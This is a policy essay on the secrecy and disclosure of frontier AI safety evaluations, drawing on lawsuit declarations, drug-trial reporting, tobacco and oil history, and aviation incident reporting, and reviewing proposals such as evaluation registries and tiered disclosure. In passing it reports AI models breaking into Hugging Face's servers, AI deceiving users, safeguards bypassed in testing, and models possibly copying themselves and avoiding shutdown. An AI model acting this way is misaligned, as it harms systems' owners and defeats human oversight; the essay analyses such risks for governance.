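Openness doesn't always increase trust. In 2013, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues tested how government transparency affects trust in the Netherlands and South Korea, and found weak and sometimes negative effects. People who learn how a decision was made may not like the process. Lower trust can be reasonable, as when a reader learns that a company's safeguards failed.

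### What an editor, a senator and two businesspeople couldn't do

The most detailed accounts of the effects of secrecy come from sworn statements in Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House's framework for reviewing AI models. These statements are limited as evidence because they all support one side, as Protect Democracy's list of filings shows, and because they concern the framework's text, criteria and participants, not the results of model tests.

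In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), Justin Hendrix, who edits the non-profit publication Tech Policy Press, testifies that coverage of the framework has to rely on anonymous sources, inference and officials' descriptions of documents that no journalist has seen. Reporters can't check official statements against the text or tell readers which companies take part. Hendrix doesn't claim that the arrangement favours government insiders or benefactors, but he wanted to investigate whether it does and couldn't get the basic facts.

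The press covered the subject despite the secrecy. Hendrix lists five articles that his publication ran on it between June and August. But the secrecy left some of them with little solid evidence, including on open-weight models. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), everything the public knew about how the framework treats these models came from unnamed people who had attended or heard about White House meetings. These sources said that the framework leaves the models out. A Tech Policy Press article then argued that it should include them, but could say only that it "apparently" didn't. The people who had seen the framework had effectively decided which part of it the public would debate.

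*Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) describes the California senator's work on SB 813, a bill to set up a voluntary system in which independent organizations would verify AI safety. Becker wanted to know whether the state's standards should build on the federal framework or depart from it, but no member of the legislature was allowed to read it either. Federal officials had meanwhile suggested that state AI laws might be invalid where they conflict with federal policy. Becker contrasts this with the history of SB 813, in which consumer groups read an early version, objected to a liability provision, and dropped their opposition after legislators removed the provision.

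Becker's testimony shows that legislators have trouble fitting their laws to rules they can't read. They can still act without the evidence, since three states have passed disclosure laws without seeing the results of confidential tests. Lack of expertise can also lead politicians to rely on the companies. A September appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on frontier developers to agree among themselves on a slower pace, partly because they "have the technical expertise", but it also calls for outsiders to be able to verify the agreement.

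Tom Chavez, an investor who helps found AI companies, says in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026) that his firm can't judge whether a new company's underlying model might become unavailable, and that secret rules favour the established companies that know them. He doesn't object to regulation itself. He has built businesses under strict privacy laws, including some that existed because those laws created a need for their products. His statement is better evidence of commercial harm than of harm to public debate, although companies that don't know the rules also can't comment usefully on them.

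Arthur Rothrock has the most direct experience. His company, Legion, makes software for lawyers. It lost access to Fable 5 without notice on 12 June, while two engineers were in the middle of their work, and got it back 18 days later. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), he says Legion can't tell whether to spend scarce engineering time on backup models, because it doesn't know what would trigger another suspension. Rothrock is not a neutral witness, since Legion had sued the government over the order behind the suspension and dropped the case when access returned.

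One of Rothrock's observations doesn't depend on his neutrality. The capability that reportedly worried the government was also available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover. He writes that outsiders can't distinguish a neutral security judgment from an arbitrary one. The officials may have had good evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous, but they gave outsiders no means of defending or challenging the decision.

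When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, it could draw on published documents, but critics in the June dispute over Fable 5 had nothing comparable.

Hendrix, Becker, Chavez and Rothrock all said at the end of August that records released many months later would come too late for the decisions they faced. Rothrock had filed his own requests for government records in June, and the first agency to respond took 58 days to say it would not speed up his request.

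### The case for telling the public less

A published result can be useful even if only a few hundred people read it, provided that some of them are competent and have no stake in the answer. A biologist who finds a mistake in a virology test, for example, can tell a journalist, who can report it to the public. Such readers matter because the public rarely reads technical results. The survey evidence suggests that most people missed even a widely reported finding that AI can deceive its users, so few will study the confidence intervals in a virology test.

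A stronger objection is that partial disclosure can mislead. If a developer publishes only its best results, readers may end up with a worse picture than if it had published none and they had remained unsure. The players in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment made this kind of mistake even though they knew the rules. This is a reason not to publish a favourable selection, but it doesn't show that a list of every test, with a short explanation of what is missing, would mislead readers.

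Another worry is that alarming results will frighten people. Officials have some reason to think so, since vaccine acceptance fell when people read about a vaccine's negative features. But many people are already concerned about AI, even though results have been withheld. In Verasight's poll, 87% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could help develop biological or chemical weapons, and in Quinnipiac's, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

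Quinnipiac's two 2026 polls offer a rough check on whether bad news about AI worsens public opinion of it. Between March and September, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and warnings about rogue AI agents became common. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question was about daily life, so it may have missed a growing fear of disasters, and good news about AI in those months may have offset the bad.

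## What medicine, tobacco and aviation show about withheld results

Outsiders can't compare what AI developers publish about safety with everything the developers have found. Researchers have made this comparison for drugs, because American drug companies must give their regulator results that may never appear in a journal. For tobacco and oil, internal documents eventually showed what the companies had known. In all three fields secrecy misled the public, but in aviation a different kind of secrecy has brought out more information.

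### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It states in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Later it submits the results and the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore can't drop a disappointing trial or switch to a measure that makes the drug look better after seeing the results.

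Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to search medical journals for an article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. For the eight older drugs, they relied on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

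| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | In print as positive | In print as not positive | Not in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed to show the drug worked. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. About half of this gap comes from missing trials and half from misleading articles. If the journals had described the 51 published trials as the FDA did, 37 (73%) would have appeared positive.

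In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the measure chosen in advance, so each article highlighted another result. Nine of the 11 left out the original measure.

The journal articles made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full data did. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files. All 12 drugs looked better in the articles, by 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so the articles exaggerated a real benefit.

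Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the bad results or the journals had rejected them. AI developers write and publish their own system cards, so rejection by a journal can't explain why a result is missing from one.

The antidepressant trials are a real example of the selective disclosure in Milgrom's model, but doctors, unlike Milgrom's buyer, had no easy way to learn that 23 trials were missing.

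Nobody could repeat this study for frontier AI today. No American agency licenses the models, so none holds a complete file of each developer's tests. The EU's AI Office could attempt a comparison but would have to keep much of the comparison confidential.

A researcher with the full file would also find selective reporting harder to show in AI than in drug trials. Antidepressant trials all test whether patients improve more on the drug than on a placebo, and researchers name each trial's main measure beforehand. AI testing has few agreed measures, and Bommasani and colleagues write that it lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. If a developer opens its system card with a reassuring score on one virology test and omits a worrying score on another, a critic can't show that the developer switched measures unless it had named one in advance.

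### Trial registration and who complies with it

A trial registry is a public list where researchers record a trial and what it will measure before it starts. Even if the results never appear, outsiders know that the trial took place. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months.

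The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials. It also requires the sponsor, the organisation in charge of the trial, to post results on the registry within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The detailed rules took effect a decade later, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

Reporting has improved since the 2008 study. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same title, covers 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of these trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were reported accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up lists four accurate reports among 37 older trials, while the original paper lists three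 among 36.) Six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article that led with a more favourable analysis. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

The follow-up's list of trials hints that registration helped. It gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in some form. Six of the eight trials without a number were not. But those eight may be older trials, from a time when companies were less likely to register or publish. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. The study is also small, and all eight badly reported trials concerned two drugs.

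Many sponsors of clinical trials have ignored the duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. Companies did better than universities, and the US government did worst, at 31% on time. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by then, but they found no record of any fine.

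Newer figures are only a little better. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered, and in March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency didn't say what period its figure is for, so it isn't safe to compare that figure with the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found. Results also tend to arrive late. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit across 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

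Modest enforcement seems to work. For *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) obtained 57 private warning letters that the FDA had sent about missing results. After receiving the letters, more than 90% of the recipients posted their results, typically in about three weeks. The FDA chose whom to write to, so other sponsors might respond less well, but a letter takes so little effort that it is worth trying. The agency has been much slower to take formal action. In mid-2026 its public table, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, listed eight formal notices and no fines. The FDA sent two more notices in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

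Even a poorly enforced law is probably better than none. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the registry for 46% of the trials it sampled, and cites 77% for trials covered by federal requirements. The two groups differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Europe has had similar trouble with a similar rule. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private trials completed in France in 2021, but only 21% of public ones.

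An AI registry would be easier to police than a clinical trial registry, because so few companies build frontier models that one journalist could quickly check them all. DeVito and colleagues also found that sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report results. This is encouraging, because frontier developers run many tests.

The drug law's deadlines would suit AI badly. A drug result that arrives a year late is still useful because doctors may prescribe the drug for decades, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. The law also lets companies delay results for products that the FDA has not yet approved, and DeVito and colleagues set aside 666 trials with such delays. An equivalent exception for unreleased AI models would cover the models that outsiders know least about.

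Trial results also rarely help anyone do harm, whereas a detailed result on pathogens might. An AI registry would therefore need security exceptions, but the drug registry shows that exceptions can hinder enforcement. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps one field private for commercial reasons. DeVito and colleagues had to exclude trials whose legal status depended on that field, because they couldn't tell whether the sponsors were breaking the law.

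### What tobacco and oil companies knew

Independent researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, as Bommasani and colleagues recount in their report for California. But one executive explained that "doubt is our product." The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported research organisations that would call for more studies.

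This delayed regulation of the industry. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal regulation, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

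The oil industry's research began almost as early. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with what Bommasani and colleagues describe as "63%-83% accuracy", in line with academic projections. The company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer from Stanford had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Journalists published many of Exxon's internal documents in 2015, and oil companies have since faced lawsuits over what they knew.

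People outside both industries had their own evidence of the danger. Anyone with death records could study smoking, and academics ran their own climate models. The companies mainly hid that their own scientists agreed with the critics, because admitting it would have made the danger much harder to dispute. With frontier AI, outsiders often have no evidence of their own, particularly about models used only inside a company. A developer that wanted to hide a danger would have less need to manufacture doubt, because few people could raise the alarm.

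Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't accusing AI companies of having the same motives. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, which is quite unlike the tobacco industry's behaviour in 1954. The two cases are a skewed sample, because they became famous only after the concealment came to light. They show that companies can hide a known danger for decades, but not how often this happens.

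As with tobacco and oil, but unlike medicine, no licensing regulator already holds the AI companies' research. It took lawsuits, leaks and archives to bring out what the tobacco and oil companies knew. Lawyers may be able to use the same methods against an AI developer, but the tobacco settlement came 44 years after the industry's statements of 1954. Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI is changing too fast for a decades-long debate like the one the United States had over seat belts.

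The harms were also easier to agree on than those of AI, because people accepted deaths and temperatures as the right things to measure even while they argued about the causes. Tobacco companies had no legitimate reason to keep their lung cancer studies secret, since the studies were of no use to an attacker. AI developers sometimes do have a security reason to withhold results, which makes it harder to tell when they are withholding them to protect sales.

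### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers see many mistakes that nearly cause an accident, but they have good reason to keep quiet if they expect punishment for reporting them. In 2001 Denmark passed a law to encourage reporting. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that staff must report incidents, but the law protects them from penalties and makes it an offence to reveal their identity. The protection applies only if they report within 72 hours, and it doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs.

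Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, said that controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 a year. Flying in Denmark had presumably not become much more dangerous, so nearly all of the increase must have come from events that controllers would not have reported before.

Danish aviation authorities keep the names of people who report safety problems secret but publish the lessons. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Danish officials described many reports of cases where an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use. The regulator, airports and air traffic services acted on these reports. Each year the regulator publishes a summary and analysis of the reports it receives and briefly describes its response. The paper doesn't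 show that accidents fell as a result, which would be hard to establish in a small country with few accidents.

The United States has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes the identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database.

Without legal protection, a reporting system may go unused. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had run a central reporting system for several years when its safety chiefs concluded that it wasn't working. According to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol*, they blamed the many countries that didn't protect reports or the people who made them. *Procedural justice for all* explains why staff might worry and cites a maintenance engineer who fought in the courts for eight years against being held accountable.

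The Danish system is good evidence that AI incident reporting could be both confidential and useful to the public. Its yearly summaries explain what went wrong and how officials responded, while California's law provides only for anonymised totals. Denmark also protects everyone whose job is to report, whereas California's new whistleblower protection covers only some of a developer's staff.

But Danish law protects a controller who admits a mistake, whereas most secrecy in AI protects the company that sells the product. An engineer at an AI developer has much the same reason to fear reporting as a controller, but the developer has a commercial interest in silence. The Danish results don't show that promising a company confidentiality makes it more honest. Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI because there are only a few frontier developers. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders,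 so a published account need not identify anyone.

Aviation also has clearer definitions. Controllers know when two aircraft are too close together, but AI developers haven't agreed on what counts as a near miss. Airports and aircraft stay in use for decades, so a yearly summary is rarely out of date. A similar summary for AI would stay useful longer if it covered lasting problems, such as staff dismissing an alert, rather than the quirks of one model.

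A report about a confusing runway sign is unlikely to help an attacker, but one explaining how to get around a model's safeguards could. Officials might have to leave out the method and publish only what kind of safeguard failed, at least until the developer fixes the flaw.

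## Proposals for spreading knowledge and authority more widely

Some reformers want more people to have information about frontier models. Others want more people to have the authority to interpret that information or act on it. If a developer publishes a virology score but only its scientists can tell legislators whether the score is worrying, the legislators have more information but depend on the developer as much as before.

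### An evaluation registry

An evaluation registry is a public list of tests that developers or outsiders will run or have run, whether or not anyone publishes the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a procedure that could supply one. Two of the ten researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office. Before collecting any data, an evaluator writes down the test's purpose, what it will measure and how the answers will be analysed, and files this plan in a time-stamped repository. The evaluator can still depart from the plan, but explains any changes in a final report so that readers can see them.

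Hardly anyone seems to file plans for AI evaluations in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests). The database's field for a link to such a plan is empty for every benchmark, perhaps partly because the database draws on automated sources that weren't designed to find these plans. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organization, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. A reader who finds a single score therefore has little reason to assume that a second tester would get the same one.

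In Dye's model, a developer can hide a bad result because outsiders don't know whether it has a result at all. A registry removes that uncertainty for every listed test, and once the planned end date has passed, readers can reasonably assume that an unreported result is bad. This only works if the entry is public. Carro and colleagues would also allow private registration, which helps an auditor but not a journalist. For a sensitive test, the registry could publish the subject and dates and keep the rest of the plan sealed.

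Filing plans in advance requires mostly staff time, and it may save some of that time later. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AISI has said that the practice speeds up its work.

A developer could cheat by running a test privately and registering it only after seeing a good score. Carro and colleagues suggest letting reviewers comment on plans, since a developer that has already finished the test risks having to change it and start again. They also suggest separating the tests that engineers use during development from those reserved for the final model. A registry could then leave out routine checks and list only the tests that inform a decision to release or use a model. Only someone with access to the developer's logs could catch an unregistered test, so a registry would work much better alongside audits.

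Conferences and journals may be able to act sooner than legislatures. Medical journals increased trial registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, use its influence in a similar way. But developers can publish system cards without a conference, so NeurIPS has less power over them than the journals had over drug companies.

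### Tiered disclosure and a worked example

Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Under the proposal, openness is the default, and evaluators should always disclose a test's purpose and method, the model version, the uncertainty in the score and their own ties to the developer. They should withhold working attacks on safeguards, questions that could help someone make a weapon, and enough of the question set to keep it out of training data. They can explain how they wrote and checked the dangerous questions instead of publishing them.

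Suppose a government institute asks a helpful-only version of a new model 100 questions about rescuing virology experiments that have gone wrong. The institute and the developer have already agreed that a score above 60 would call for stronger safeguards, and the model scores 83. The testers also find two prompts that get the same answers from the version meant for customers, and the developer blocks both before release. The table divides ISED's trusted bodies into a regulator and a tester with security clearance, and adds an accredited researcher.

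| Recipient | What they receive | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The public, on release day | The subject and dates of the test, how experts wrote the questions, and which version of the model they tested. The score of 83 out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, and the agreed limit of 60. The fact that testers got past the safeguards twice and that the developer has blocked both routes. Who paid for the test. | Whether the questions were good ones and whether the fix works |
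| An accredited researcher, under a confidentiality agreement | All of the above, ten harmless sample questions, the marking scheme, and a right or wrong mark for each of the 100 questions without its text. Supervised use of the model to try her own questions. | The other questions and the two prompts |
| A regulator | The institute's full report without the questions or prompts, the developer's reply, its reasons for releasing the model, and any objections from staff on either side | Whether a particular answer would work in a laboratory |
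| A cleared tester at another institute | All 100 questions, the model's answers, the two prompts, and access to both versions of the model | What other tests the developer ran |

The developer also gets the prompts, because it has to block them. The regulator gets less virology detail than the cleared tester but more information about the decision to release, because its job is to judge whether the developer kept its promises. It can ask the tester about a particular answer rather than hold another copy of the questions that could leak.

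Members of the public can't repeat the test, but they can see that even the low end of the interval is above the limit, and ask what the developer did about it. The institute should commit to a publication date before it knows the score, because if it delayed only alarming results, any delay would reveal that the result was alarming.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* already proposes a standard for much of the public version. It sets out what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, and was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier companies. Some developers also have rough tiers. Anthropic promises summaries to the public and notice to the US government, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the company doesn't require anyone outside to replicate its results.

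Each test would need several versions of its report, secure storage for the restricted ones, and vetting for the people who see them. A worse problem is that whoever assigns the tiers can call an embarrassing fact dangerous and restrict it. Agreeing on the contents of the public tier in advance would prevent much of this, because the institute would have to publish the score whether it was 23 or 83. The regulator could check the remaining choices. But if the regulator also wants secrecy, the public has no protection, which is a good reason to have a cleared tester who works for a different government.

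### A duty on government testers to publish

In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd asked the White House to allow CAISI to publish. A law could go further and require it to. For example, CAISI could have to issue a short public notice for every completed evaluation within a fixed time of the model's release, stating the reason for anything left out. The public would then at least have a list of the evaluations that CAISI does not currently disclose.

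The main proposals put to Congress in 2026 are more about who tests models than who sees the results. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive urged lawmakers in June to fund the Commerce Department's testing and reject a system of approvals before release. That would have strengthened CAISI and left the decision to release a model with its developer. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September the company wanted mandatory national rules, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". These gates seem similar to the approvals Altman had opposed, although that depends on who decides whether a model has passed. Between the two requests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company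 would also benefit from following one national law instead of several state ones.

OpenAI then backed a measure in the House's FRONTIER Act that would require safety reviews by third parties, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Chinese newswire 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *OpenAI支持美国国会两党AI安全法案* (2026), adds that leading companies would have to let the assessors examine how they develop advanced models and what safeguards they use. This access would not by itself make the assessors' findings public.

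The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group's framework would give the federal government more information about this use, which often gets little attention in system cards.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). AISI will therefore probably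 have to keep relying on developers' consent for now.

That reliance is the best argument against a duty to publish, because a developer could respond by refusing to let the institute test its models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The record so far is mildly reassuring, since CAISI's predecessor published results on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024 and both companies still have agreements with the centre. But a few published reports are much easier for companies to accept than the publication of every bad result. A legal right of access would solve this problem, because a developer couldn't then threaten to withdraw.

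CAISI could afford a one-page notice even on its $10 million budget. Some prestige is also at stake, because *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national efforts, includes public findings from official evaluations among its indicators.

### Access for accredited researchers

In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez argue that outside testing can't be fully impartial while developers decide who gets access, what they may study and when access ends. They suggest secure ways for trusted researchers to examine a model's internals, under rules that don't leave these choices to the developers. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has studied the security of such access to closed models for both independent researchers and evaluation companies.

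A public agency or a group of universities could vet researchers, who would then work in a secure room or on a remote machine that prevents them from copying the model's files. Some of this work requires more than a chat window. For example, the UN panel explains that researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can't check whether such a classifier works on a closed model without access to that activity.

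Each person with access could leak information, and the files of a frontier model are worth a lot to a thief. This is a reason for strict controls, but developers already accept the risk for some outsiders. Anthropic, for example, let a METR researcher work inside the company for weeks. The body that vets researchers could also become a gatekeeper and quietly turn away critics. It should have to explain its decisions and hear appeals, and two or three such bodies would be safer than one.

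### Scientific panels

Most legislators would still need help interpreting all of this information. Two international groups of scientists already try to provide it. One, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UN General Assembly set up the other, a scientific panel on AI, in August 2025.

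| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Bengio as chair, more than 100 contributing experts and an international advisory panel | 40 experts from all regions, appointed by the General Assembly, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Mandate | Summarize the science of advanced AI's safety | Summarize evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, without prescribing policy |
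| Unpublished test results | No power to demand them | No power to demand them |
| Output so far | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, brief on the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 |

The UN's AI panel works quickly for a body of its kind. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel published its brief less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR released their accounts of the July attack, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. The UN doesn't review or approve the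 panel's findings, so governments without an AI testing institute could get an assessment of the incident that was not written by OpenAI or the US government. But the panel couldn't order OpenAI to hand over the transcripts that METR never saw.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, doubt that the panel has shown its independence. The panel warns that developers test their own products, yet takes much of its evidence on capabilities from developers and people close to them. Its mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus, but the report mostly presents a broad consensus. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, and publishes no declarations of members' interests. Four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on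 Foreign Relations. One of the critics, Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Anyone summarizing the evidence on frontier models has to use the developers' results, because little other evidence exists. The panel can still say which findings depend on them. Tucker and colleagues also recommend a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding. Declarations of interest would cost almost nothing, and the panel should publish them before its next report.

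Bengio helps to lead both groups, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected ones. Both would be more useful if a few members could read unpublished results in confidence and tell the public whether the published summaries were fair. Developers and the US government would probably refuse to show virology questions to all 40 members of a panel that includes Chinese and Russian experts, but they might let a small, vetted subgroup see some of the tests.

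### Publicly funded computing

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on the most advanced AI. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. The policy itself bothers Konwinski less than the company's assumption that it was entitled to make that decision.

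He proposes a "research commons" where scientists could work without joining one of these companies. It would have frontier-scale computing, access to leading models, and public and philanthropic money. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Existing public schemes are more modest. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a national AI research resource in 2024, and SB 53 created a group to plan a Californian computing cluster called CalCompute.

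Konwinski's main precedent is the internet, which grew fast partly because its designers kept its protocols open to everyone. It is a good precedent for innovation but a weaker one for safety, because email protocols couldn't help anyone make a pathogen, while Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help develop biological weapons.

Public money would go much further on studying models than on building them. The largest training runs may soon cost $1 billion, which would pay for about 2,500 times the model access that METR used to investigate the July incident. But computers alone don't let researchers study a closed model they can't access, so a commons would also need the kind of access that Asawa and Gonzalez propose.

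Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions too, partly so that governments can get technical advice from people who don't work for the companies they regulate. They thank Konwinski for comments on their draft, so the two views aren't independent. They acknowledge that frontier developers once had similar aims, until the cost of research led them to seek investors. To avoid this, they propose permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists. That might keep investors out, but it wouldn't guarantee independence. The White House was reportedly able to stop CAISI from publishing even though CAISI is publicly funded.

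### Joint studies by researchers who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method. It requires few resources, and neither side can easily dismiss a test that it helped to design.

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Together they looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that a model could copy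 itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

This result suggests that publishing more tests is unlikely to end the argument about AI risk, since most of the disagreement evidently came from something other than missing test results. But joint studies could do better on narrower questions, such as why two organizations get different scores for the same model, or whether a virology score predicts what a novice can do in a laboratory. They also produce a list of results that both sides would take seriously, which would help a government decide what developers should publish first.

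### Citizens' panels with power to demand evidence

The citizens who met in Belgium and in Stanford's online exercise could discuss only what their organizers gave them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued in *Open Democracy* (2020) that randomly selected assemblies should be able to make laws as well as give advice. A smaller step would be to let a citizens' panel on AI demand documents and witnesses from developers and government testers.

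American grand juries already have such powers. A federal grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens can subpoena a company's records, and its members must keep them secret. California's counties also have civil grand juries, which examine local government records and publish reports that officials must answer. An AI panel could similarly ask why a developer released the model that scored 83, read the reasons in private, and publish its conclusion without the details. It would cost more than an advisory panel because it would need lawyers, technical staff and a secure place to meet.

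A citizens' panel could get answers from a cleared tester without seeing the virology questions, which most citizens can't judge and which 60 people are more likely to leak than six. For example, the panel could require the tester to say publicly whether the published summary left out any result above the agreed limit. That would make the tester answerable to someone other than the developer or the government. The citizens would still have to trust the tester about the science, and nobody has shown that a panel would use such powers well on a subject this technical.

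### Open release of model weights

The most far-reaching proposal is to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Publishing the weights spreads both information and authority, because outsiders no longer need permission to test the model or publish what they find.

Outsiders can repeat the developer's tests on an open-weight model and run new ones, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They can retrain it to see what a criminal could make it do and look inside it for signs of dishonesty. The developer can't close their accounts or quietly change the model during a study. Users also keep control, since the June order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could not have switched off copies of an open-weight model.

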